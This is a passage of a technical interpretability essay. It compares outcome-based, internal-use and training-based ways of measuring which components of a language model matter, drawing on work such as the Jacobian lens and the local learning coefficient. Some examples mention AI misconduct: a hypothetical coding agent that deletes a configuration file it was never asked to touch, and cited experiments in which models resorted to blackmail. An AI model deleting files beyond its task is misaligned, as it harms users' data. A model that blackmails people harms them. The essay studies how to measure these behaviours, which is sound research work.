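Necessity and sufficiency can differ completely. If a crucial intermediate result appears twice in the working, neither statement of it is necessary, because the other remains, but either may be sufficient. If the answer is the sum of two intermediate results, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. On 100 mathematics texts, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between ranking tokens by necessity and ranking them by sufficiency, so knowing a token's necessity is practically no help in predicting its sufficiency.

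Calculating either score exactly takes a separate run for every token, so Zhao and colleagues approximated both with derivatives, which takes one backward pass through the network per score. They combined the scores, deleted the lowest-ranked tokens, and trained models on the shortened texts to teach them to write shorter working. On a set of school mathematics problems, two 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 1.3 and 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. They lost 2.1 and 4.3 points with the best competing method, which ranks tokens with a separate model.

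These scores are based on the outcome but involve no rollouts. The rest of the working stays as the model wrote it, so the sentence that proposed converting to decimal would get no credit for the calculation that followed. The method also requires the right answer in advance. It is useful for finding what the answer draws on in a finished text, but it could easily miss a component that changes the course of the reasoning.

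### A derivative in spite of the sampling

Derivatives are attractive because a single backward pass scores every component at once. The commenter on *Renormalization Redux* says they can't be used for whole texts because generating text involves sampling, and the 2026 conference slides for *Thought Branches* by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues also list "non-differentiable" among the obstacles to interpreting reasoning models. Resampling avoids the problem because it needs no derivatives, but it is also possible to differentiate the average outcome without differentiating through the sampling step.

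Let $\lambda$ be the strength of a component, with $\lambda = 1$ for the intact network and $\lambda = 0$ for removal. Let $P_\lambda(y)$ be the probability of the rollout $y$, and let $f(y)$ be 1 if $y$ has the outcome of interest and 0 if not. The rate of that outcome is

$$J(\lambda) = \sum_y P_\lambda(y)\, f(y).$$

Changing $\lambda$ makes some texts more likely and others less, but it doesn't change the outcome of any given text. Only $P_\lambda$ therefore needs differentiating. Since the derivative of $\ln P$ is the derivative of $P$ divided by $P$,

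$$\frac{dJ}{d\lambda} = \sum_y f(y)\,\frac{dP_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \sum_y P_\lambda(y)\, f(y)\,\frac{d \ln P_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda}.$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y)\,s(y)\big], \qquad s(y) = \sum_t \frac{d}{d\lambda} \ln p_\lambda(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

This is the score-function gradient. To compute it, the program draws the tokens and then treats them as fixed. The log-probability of a fixed token is a smooth function of the activations, so one backward pass gives $s(y)$ for every component. Multiplying $s(y)$ by $f(y)$ and averaging over rollouts gives each component's effect on the outcome.

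The probabilities of all texts always sum to 1, so $s(y)$ averages to zero. If a component affects only whether a tangent occurs, and the answer doesn't depend on the tangent, then $f$ and $s$ are independent and their product also averages to zero. In the long run, the method therefore gives such a component a score of zero, which is the correct score under the outcome view.

The difficulty is how long the run has to be. Given the text so far, each term in $s(y)$ averages to zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up over the text. For a component whose contribution to the logits is proportional to $\lambda$, the total variance is $2F$, where $F$ is its Fisher score summed over the whole rollout. The effect on next-token predictions drops out of the average but adds noise to the estimate, so the component that starts harmless tangents has one of the noisiest estimates.

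Part of the noise is avoidable. Because $s$ averages to zero, subtracting a constant from $f$ leaves the expected result unchanged. If the outcome occurs at rate $q$ and is independent of $s$, subtracting $q$ reduces the variance per rollout from $2Fq$ to $2Fq(1-q)$, a factor of ten when $q = 0.9$. The standard error over $N$ rollouts is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2F\,q(1-q)}{N}}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ and $F = 1$ nat, a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 800 rollouts, which can be reused for every component. At $F = 100$ nats, the same standard error requires 80,000 rollouts.

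A derivative can also mispredict the effect of removing a component, because it describes only small changes. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.999 and a component adds 10 to that answer's logit. The derivative predicts that removing the component will lower the probability by 1 percentage point, but the probability actually falls to 0.04. Averaging the derivative over all strengths of the component from 0 to 1 would give the exact effect, but each component would then need its own rollouts, so the method would no longer save computation.

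### How many rollouts it takes

If a researcher removes components one at a time, the cost follows from the standard error of a difference between two rates. Near 50%, with $N$ rollouts for each condition, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{N}}.$$

A change of 5 percentage points equals two standard errors when $N$ is 800. The intact model's 800 rollouts can be reused for every comparison, but each altered model needs 800 of its own. For 10,000 components, about as many as Bushnaq and colleagues found in their small model, that comes to 8 million rollouts. At 1,000 tokens each, they would take 8 billion tokens, compared with 1.77 billion for all of *Forking Fast*.

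Even this many rollouts would be too few for a reliable ranking. If none of the 10,000 components had any effect, about 450 would still pass a threshold of two standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to four would bring the expected number below one, but detecting the same 5-point change would then take 3,200 rollouts per component. Rare outcomes need even more rollouts. If a model does something dangerous in one rollout out of 10,000, it takes around 40,000 rollouts to show that removing a component stops it.

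Several shortcuts reduce the sampling needed to score text. *Forking Fast* detects the abrupt changes and averages over neighbouring tokens between them. When the experimenters sampled at every fourth token, this made 30 samples per position as informative as about 100, though it did not help at the largest forks. In a study of how a model judges job applications, Macar and colleagues sampled only one new rollout per sentence, but did so for hundreds of texts and then averaged over groups of similar sentences. Both methods combine samples from tokens or sentences that probably have similar effects. Components have no such natural order, although a researcher could remove them in groups first and split up only the groups that matter.

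The next-token score can help as a filter. By Pinsker's inequality, a component whose total divergence over the model's own rollouts is at most 0.005 nats can't change the rate of any outcome by more than 5 percentage points. Anyone who only cares about larger changes can drop such components without sampling any altered rollouts, although few components may meet such a strict limit.

It might also be possible to predict the outcome from the activations and skip the rest of the rollout. Zur and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the distribution of final answers from the residual stream at a single token. On ten questions, its predictions were within 0.11 nats of the sampled distribution on average, compared with 0.19 for a map that used the activations of a different model reading the same text. The activations therefore seem to hold some information about the outcome that the words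 alone do not. But the maps were tested on other tokens from the training texts, and neighbouring tokens tend to have nearly the same outcome distribution, so both errors would probably be larger on new texts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* also reports that simple classifiers can pick out the important sentences from a model's activations. A map trained on the intact network may fail once someone removes a component, and a component score would need it to work in exactly that case.

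### Someone has to choose the outcome

Even with enough computing power to calculate the scores, researchers would still have to choose what to count as an outcome, and the scores depend on that choice.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. Halfway through, the agent decides that an old configuration file is in the way and deletes it. It then says it will go back to the test, repairs it, and truthfully reports in its final message that the test passes. If the outcome is the final message or the test result, the component that led the agent to delete the file scores zero. The text has returned to the topic, as it did after the remark about railway time, but the file is still gone. The component can get a nonzero score only if the researcher thinks to record the state of the disk as well as the text.

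A component's score depends on how the outcomes are grouped, even when the researcher records the right thing. In the blackmail experiments, explicit blackmail and veiled threats were separate categories. A component that only turns one into the other scores above zero under this grouping, but would score zero if the two were merged. By the data-processing inequality, merging categories can never raise a score. If every text goes into the same group, all components score zero. When each text is its own outcome, the score is the total next-token divergence over the rollout, so the next-token view is the special case of the outcome view in which every difference in wording counts.

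Defenders of the outcome view can answer that stating the choice of categories is better than hiding it, because anyone can then dispute it. The choice also doesn't have to be final. A researcher who stores the 800 rollouts can check them for accuracy, length, politeness and threats without generating new text. But each additional check increases the number of chance findings, and a researcher would find the deletion in the coding agent's rollouts only if the stored text included the commands the agent ran.

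## The view that what matters is what the rest of the network uses

On the internal view, a component matters if the rest of the network uses what it computes. This view is meant to avoid the need to choose an outcome, which the outcome view requires, because a network's later layers respond to some parts of an activation and not to others before the model produces any token.

Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream affect a layer only through their sum. The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) then have the same effect on it, so for that layer the sum is signal and the difference is noise. This follows from the layer's weights alone, whatever the reader's purpose.

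The view also helps tell a component from its backup, which output measures can't always do. In the intact network, the next layer receives the normal component's contribution and nothing from an inactive backup. Braun and colleagues had a similar reason for making their third type of end-to-end autoencoder match later activations as well as the output. The view also separates information a network uses from information that is merely present. For example, Ma and Rui could read the rhyme at the line break in two models that didn't use it there.

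Tangents are still a problem for the internal view. In the train example, the railway neuron makes "Railways" more likely by changing what later layers compute, so this view also counts the neuron as mattering, whether or not it affects the arrival time.

### Derivatives between layers

The derivative of a later layer's activations shows how strongly that layer responds to a small change in each direction. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, used such derivatives to choose new axes for every layer of a network and to discard the directions that later layers don't use. The method works backwards:

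1. Choose the layers to analyse and start with the last. Centre its activations and rotate them so that the axes are the principal components.
2. Go back one layer. Centre and rotate its activations in the same way, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest so that each has a variance of 1.
3. For every data point, compute the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of each feature in the following layer with respect to each direction in this one.
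4. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its singular value decomposition. Rotate the activations to line up with the input directions it gives, drop those with singular values near zero, and multiply each of the others by its singular value.
5. Repeat until the earliest layer.

Apart from a constant factor, the squared singular value for a direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$s(v)^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\,v\|^2\big],$$

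the average squared response of the next layer to a small step along $v$.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates $a$ and $b$ have variances of 9 and 1, and the next layer computes only $0.1a + 2b$. Ranking by variance puts $a$ first. Step 2 rescales both coordinates to a variance of 1, so the same output becomes $0.3a' + 2b'$. The method keeps this combination, which is almost entirely $b'$, and drops the direction perpendicular to it, which varies just as much but has no effect on the next layer. Because of the rescaling, multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 no longer changes the ranking.

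Bushnaq and Heimersheim's team then measured how strongly each feature influenced each feature in the next layer, and deleted the weakest links to see how many the network needed. They compared the results with plain principal components. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and an image classifier, the new axes isolated more of the features that the computation depended on, and in the classifier the features also had fewer strong links. The method failed on language models, where the links became only slightly sparser in a model with one million parameters and no sparser in the small GPT-2, and the features were no easier to interpret.

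In the comments on the forum post *The Local Interaction Basis*, one person suspected that the derivatives were missing something. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one position hardly responds to small changes, but a larger change could redirect it completely. Someone replied that averaging derivatives along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results, and blamed the assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, no set of perpendicular axes can give each feature its own axis.

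Two of the method's developers, Bushnaq and Braun, have since worked on splitting up weights instead of activations, using the model's output as the standard. Researchers have also reused averaged Jacobians for a different purpose, to find out what an activation makes a model likely to write.

### Changes that later layers damp

Derivatives describe small changes, but a network may absorb small changes and react sharply to larger ones. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this by moving gradually from one real activation to another. They took the activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token, and measured

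$$d(\alpha) = \big\|F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B - A)\big)\big\|,$$

where $F$ runs the rest of the network on the first prompt and returns the final residual stream, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

For prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the output hardly changed at first, jumped over a short stretch, then hardly changed again. For prompts that meant nearly the same, it changed at a steady rate. The output also changed steadily in randomly initialised models, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, so training produces the flat regions. Crossing one jump switched the sign of hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's gated neurons, so most of those switches made little difference to the output. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Heimersheim,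 one of the colleagues, later helped find flat regions in Gemma-2-9B with a different method.

In these experiments, the output tended to jump once the activation had moved roughly halfway to that of an unrelated prompt. The direction of the change also matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards various directions while keeping their length fixed, and found that sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. In one demonstration, rotating an activation by 30 degrees towards a "poverty" direction, which moves it by about half its own length, turned a neutral story into one about a man who couldn't afford food.

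There may be no size below which a change disappears. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), disturbances grew in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. At each layer, their size was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, down to the limits of numerical precision. This is compatible with a plateau that slopes gently instead of being flat, but it means that the plateau's edge depends partly on how much change a researcher decides to tolerate.

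The effect of a disturbance also depends on where it occurs. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that activations displaced in the middle layers returned towards their usual path more reliably than those displaced at the first layer or the second-to-last. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that an added vector fades exponentially over later layers, and interprets this as evidence that the network actively removes it. That interpretation may go too far, because the paper measured the fading along the vector's original direction. A vector can also fade in that direction because later layers have used it, as when they use "spider" to work out "eight".

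Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether real features behave differently from random directions. In their model of the response, a perturbation $v$ has the effect

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are feature directions, the $w_i$ are their sensitivities, and $F$ is a function of a single number. If $p = 2$, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions leaves the plateau at the same size of perturbation as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. A network that has to tell features from the interference between them should behave in the second way, since interference usually points along mixtures.

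For Gemma-2-9B, the measured values of $p$ imply the following differences.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 6% |
| Frequently active sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions optimised to affect a later layer | 2.21 | 3% |
| Average difference between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 1% |
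| Principal components | 2.03 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 1% |

The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models and when the experimenters measured the effect by KL divergence. So networks seem to respond differently to likely features than to random directions, but the difference is small. It may be larger for a network's true features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were somewhat misaligned with those features.

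This may also help explain why the derivative method failed on language models. Its score, $s(v)^2$, has the $p = 2$ form. With that form, a layer of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ independent directions to rank, and some mixtures of sensitive features outrank the least sensitive features unless all directions score the same.

A high $p$ does not establish that a direction is important. In preliminary experiments, some directions found by maximising $p$ did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus might reflect general robustness, or a tendency to pull activations back towards those that real text produces, rather than error correction in individual features.

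### Content that many later parts can use

A different approach is to look for information that many later computations can use at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes this idea from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many separate processes. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

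Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final residual stream $h_{\text{final}}$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last steps gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. The averaging is meant to capture what an activation could lead the model to write in general and to leave out effects specific to one text.

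Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises the token's logit fastest on average, ignoring normalisation. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted sums of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative coefficients. The point in the J-space nearest to an activation explained less than 10% of the variance, after subtracting what random vectors would explain.

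To test what this small part does, researchers swapped an activation's components along two J-lens vectors and left the rest unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

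A second experiment tested whether the J-space has a special role or is just one of many places where the concept can be changed. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Exchanging the part inside the J-space changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, though it held only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the concept's J-space components at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to have passed through the J-space in later layers.

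The same swap can affect different computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

The model also did not always use the information available to it. When it read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about the language and changed the famous author it chose from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Similarly, removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position ruined reasoning with unspoken steps but hardly affected tasks such as classifying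 sentiment.

The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons produced an output about ten times as large for J-lens vectors as for random directions. Some attention heads also seemed to specialise in copying J-space content between positions. Removing these heads changed the most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads, so a next-token score averaged over ordinary text would rank them low. But the model's rate of reporting concepts that the experimenters had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%.

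### What a reviewer accepted and doubted

Anthropic invited a public assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). The reviewer is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a shared "cognitive space", and considers the experiments that swap one unspoken concept for another the best evidence for it. But the reviewer doesn't think the J-lens is the definitive way to find that space, and doubts that all the more detailed claims about its structure will hold in other models.

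A list of single tokens can't name every concept. For example, a model that splits numbers into digits has no single token for twenty-two, but presumably still represents it. The reviewer also points out that if only one specialised circuit reads a piece of information, that information needn't use a shared direction. A search for broadly available content would then miss it, even if the circuit relied on it heavily.

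The reviewer's team repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests across languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. The reviewer says the failures may be due to mistakes or a weaker model. On factual questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Changing "France" could therefore work partly because its direction resembles that of "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues had argued against this explanation for Claude by showing that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

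The review takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace. It is also more cautious about experiments on whole sampled texts, such as one in which removing the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space made blackmail more common. Removing those directions may simply stop the model from writing the words, and the text it has written affects its later behavior.

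### Where the chain of uses ends

If a component matters because a later layer uses it, we still have to explain why the later layer's work matters. Pointing to an even later layer that uses that work only raises the same question.

The derivative method makes the problem visible. Let $v^\top M_\ell\, v$ be the importance of a small change $v$ at layer $\ell$, measured in the layer's original coordinates. Leaving aside constants and the directions it drops, the method computes

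$$M_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[J_\ell^\top M_{\ell+1} J_\ell\big],$$

where $J_\ell$ now contains the derivatives from layer $\ell$ to the next. Every layer's importance comes from the layer after it, except the last, where someone has to supply $M$. The Local Interaction Basis uses the identity matrix there, so all directions in the last layer count equally. If that layer holds the logits, this is the logit distance that Xu found to be a poor guide to predictions. Using the Fisher term instead would give roughly the next-token score, and using the derivative of an outcome's probability would give roughly an outcome score. The recursion passes importance backwards but doesn't create any.

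Checking only whether the next layer uses a neuron's output doesn't work either. Suppose neuron A feeds neuron B, B feeds neuron C, and nothing uses C's output. A and B both pass this test, yet all three neurons could be removed without changing the network's output. Compilers face the same problem when they remove unused code. They start from the instructions with an external effect, such as printing or saving a file, and work backwards to find what those instructions need.

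We can count how many later components respond to a signal without first ranking those components, but a high count doesn't show that the signal carries much information. Massive activations influence attention throughout many models while carrying little information about the text. The strength of the response isn't enough to establish what matters either. The tenfold figure for J-lens vectors compares the sizes of outputs, which doesn't show whether anything later depends on those outputs.

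The J-space experiments also rely on the output. The lens selects directions by their effect on logits, and an exchange counts as successful when the model's answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may favour concepts with names because producing tokens is their only way to act, and that models that can generate images might develop visual content with the same role. If so, the output helps explain which information becomes widely available.

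The regress therefore ends at the output, though not necessarily at the next token of the current text. A planted concept can leave a model's ordinary sentences unchanged and still determine its answer when someone asks what it noticed. On the internal view, that concept can count as important before anyone asks, because the network could use it in other contexts. Someone still has to choose those contexts. The J-lens averages over ordinary text, so a direction that matters only in a rare and dangerous situation would contribute very little to the average.

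## The view that what matters is what training keeps in place

Developers must choose texts and a loss to train a language model, so every model comes with a choice of contexts, and the training view uses that choice. On this view, a component matters if training holds its weights in place, meaning that moving them raises the loss and further training would move them back. If moving them leaves the loss unchanged, training doesn't push them back, and their exact values don't matter.

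The finished weights still contain evidence of this. Anyone with the weights and a sample of the training text can change the weights slightly and measure how fast the loss rises, without having to list outcomes or choose a replacement for a removed component.

### Two losses with the same minimum

Suppose a tiny network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, outputs $abx$ for the input $x$, and should always output zero. Its squared error is $(ab)^2$, apart from a constant factor. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima fill both axes, whereas a loss of $a^2+b^2$ is zero only at $a=b=0$. A minimum is called degenerate if the weights can move away from it in some direction without raising the loss, as they can with $(ab)^2$.

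Starting from $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, gradient descent on $a^2+b^2$ shrinks both weights to zero. On $(ab)^2$, it shrinks $b$ to zero but leaves $a$ at about 0.995.

Second derivatives don't fully describe degeneracy. For $(ab)^2$ they are all zero at the origin, as if both weights were free, yet moving both at once raises the loss. A better description comes from the volume of weights that keep the loss below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With both weights limited to between −1 and 1, the areas are

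$$V_{a^2+b^2} = \pi\varepsilon, \qquad V_{(ab)^2} = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

| Tolerance | Area for $a^2+b^2$ | Area for $(ab)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance divides the first area by 100. It divides the second by 5.9 and then by 7.1, and the factor approaches 10 as the tolerance falls further. Apart from the logarithm, the areas shrink like $\varepsilon^1$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The exponent is the local learning coefficient,

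$$\lambda = -\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}.$$

The quantity $\lambda$ comes from singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe it as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that halve the remaining gap in loss to the optimum. A direction along which the loss rises as a square adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, one along which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a free direction adds nothing. Rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies the volume of low-loss weights by a constant but doesn't change the exponent $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ avoids the problem that makes raw weight sizes meaningless.

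Researchers score one component by varying only its weights and holding all others at their trained values. Backups are a problem for this method too. If the loss is $(ab)^2$ and both weights are zero, varying either weight alone never changes the loss, so each scores zero, although the pair scores 1/2.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions, but a sampling program can estimate the exponent. Let $K$ be the rise in loss above its trained value, and suppose the volume of nearby weights with $K$ below $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The program draws nearby weights with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau K}$, so a larger $\tau$ makes low-loss weights more likely to be drawn. The average of $K$ over these draws is $\lambda/\tau$, and multiplying it by $\tau$ gives $\lambda$.

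Researchers usually estimate $\lambda$ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient, adds random noise, and pulls them a little towards their trained values. The pull depends on how far the weights are from those values, so rescaling a neuron can change the estimate even though it doesn't change $\lambda$.

The strength of the pull is also hard to choose. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that standard settings moved each weight in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected little except the pull. They therefore restricted the draws to a region where predictions hardly changed.

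Even there, they found no gap between steep and flat directions. The estimate is mostly a count of directions steeper than a cutoff set by $\tau$. Over part of the range they examined, raising $\tau$ a hundredfold multiplied the count by about 16. So in practice someone still has to choose a tolerance, much as Turner and colleagues had to choose a threshold for the weights of their tiny model.

### Single features in GPT-2

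In an exploratory experiment, researchers applied the coefficient to single features in GPT-2 small. They compared 500 sparse autoencoder features from one layer with 500 random directions, using 213 passages of 32 tokens.

The most successful version treats a feature's value as the network's only output. The loss is the squared difference between that value and the original one, set to zero below a threshold of one standard deviation. The coefficient then measures how tightly the weights before that layer are constrained if they must keep computing the feature. It averaged 60.7 for the autoencoder features and 21.9 for the random directions, and the best single cutoff misclassified only 0.4% of them. A second version lets the altered feature value pass through the rest of the network and measures the KL divergence in the predictions. The averages were much closer, at 52.7 and 47.8, and the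 error rate was 8.5%.

A simpler method did nearly as well. It replaced a feature by its mean on the 16 passages where the feature was most active, then measured the KL divergence, and its error rate was 1%. With so few directions, error rates of 0.4% and 1% differ by only six cases. The experimenters also chose the sampling settings by hand, looking for well-behaved estimates, and studied only one layer of one model.

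The result is weaker evidence for the training view than the clear separation suggests. Computing autoencoder features takes more precisely set weights than computing random directions, but GPT-2's training never rewarded the network for preserving any particular feature. A measure based on the original training loss would test the view more directly. The researchers defined one but left it for later work, partly because large models usually stop training before they reach a minimum of the loss.

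### How the coefficient compares with removal

Ji and colleagues tested whether the weights that training constrains belong to the components that a computation needs. They used the task of predicting the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Interventions had identified 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 attention heads and neuron blocks as the circuit for this task. In the finished model, ranking the 144 components by their estimated coefficients gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

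The comparison also covered 154 checkpoints saved during training. The typical correlation between changes in a component's count of steep directions and changes in the effect of removing it was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows more influential along directions that are already constrained, which adds nothing to the count. The two-weight example shows the same limitation, because $100a^2+100b^2$ has the same $\lambda$ as $a^2+b^2$, although the same change to the weights raises the loss 100 times as much.

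Adding up the steepness of all directions, instead of counting them, does detect such growth. But much of the agreement between this total and the effects of removal came from a trend shared across the whole model, and the total did not detect backups. For the eight heads in the first layer, changes in total steepness followed the sum of their individual removal effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

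### Shifting the training data slightly

A component's coefficient doesn't show which texts make training hold it in place. To find out, researchers use susceptibilities, which measure how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of something. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in loss when only component $C$ varies, and let $\ell_{xy}$ be the loss on token $y$ after context $x$. If a fraction $h$ of the training data is replaced by that one example, the susceptibility is

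$$\chi^C_{xy} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\partial \langle \phi_C\rangle_h}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy}-L\big],$$

where $L$ is the overall loss and the average and covariance run over sampled weights. The second form follows from a standard result in physics and makes the method practical, because one set of draws from the unaltered data serves for every example. If $C$ helps to predict $y$, changes to $C$ that damage the model overall also tend to make $y$ less likely, so the susceptibility is negative. A positive value suggests that $C$ suppresses $y$.

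In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a model with three million parameters, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95 to 99% of the variance. The next explained less than 2%, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs. This circuit continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what followed. Susceptibilities hardly correlated with the damage from removing heads, which Baker and colleagues take as a sign that susceptibilities provide new information. The weak correlation also means that a high susceptibility is not a reliable sign that removing a head would do much damage.

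In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied the method to checkpoints of the same model. They found a previously unnoticed structure that develops during training and seems to count spaces and line breaks.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context with the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fell into different clusters, while several letters used as variable names shared one. About half of the clusters (259) matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a somewhat larger model. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although clustering those models' own susceptibilities produced fewer groups. Gordon and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown the method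 to work at frontier scale.

Susceptibilities describe weights sampled around the trained ones, not what happens when training continues, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out. Retraining is a more direct test. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, then retrained the three-million-parameter model, changing how much those tokens counted. Ignoring them almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them two or four times made the heads form earlier, and models that counted them four times often had three induction heads instead of one or two. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify the data that training uses to build a component.

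### When the training loss is a next-token loss

Pretraining minimises a next-token loss, so the training view shares the faults of the next-token measure that it was supposed to avoid. If half of the training texts go off on a tangent at a certain point, a model needs to predict the tangent with a probability of one half. Component C, which only starts harmless tangents, supplies that probability. When the intact model's predictions match the frequencies in the data, the rise in loss from removing a component equals the KL divergence. Removing C therefore raises the loss by 1.61 nats, compared with 0.116 for component D, which helps to get the answer right. Training holds C in place more firmly than D, so the training view ranks the two in the same wrong order as the next-token measure.

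The overlap is also close in practice. Ji and colleagues also measured how sensitive Pythia-1B's predictions were to scaling a component's output. This sensitivity differs from the Fisher score only by a factor of two. Of their geometric measures, it most closely tracked the effect of removing a component during training, with a typical correlation of 0.98. Judging a weight by its helpfulness, as Turner and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem either, because predicting a tangent correctly is helpful.

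A defender of the view can reply that pretraining is only the start. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a whole text and receives a reward for it. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, describes pretraining, training on human preferences and training against automatic checks of mathematics and code as the same basic technique with different data. But the objective still changes what training keeps in place. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, removing C leaves the reward unchanged and removing D lowers it by 0.2, so their effects on the reward rank them correctly.

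But a reward that doesn't depend on C doesn't remove it. Pretraining produced C, and reinforcement learning may leave it unchanged, so the finished weights reflect both objectives. Developers also often penalise a model for moving away from its earlier token probabilities. Suppose the penalty is $k$ times the KL divergence of the altered model from the intact one. That divergence is 0.64 nats for C and 0.15 for D, so removing C lowers the penalised reward by $0.64k$ and removing D lowers it by $0.2+0.15k$. Once $k$ exceeds about 0.41, training again holds C in place more firmly than D.

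Tangents may also earn a higher reward just because they make answers longer. Many developers train a separate reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared, and such models tend to score long and elaborately formatted answers higher. Training with such a model could therefore preserve component C even if no user wanted the remark about railway time.

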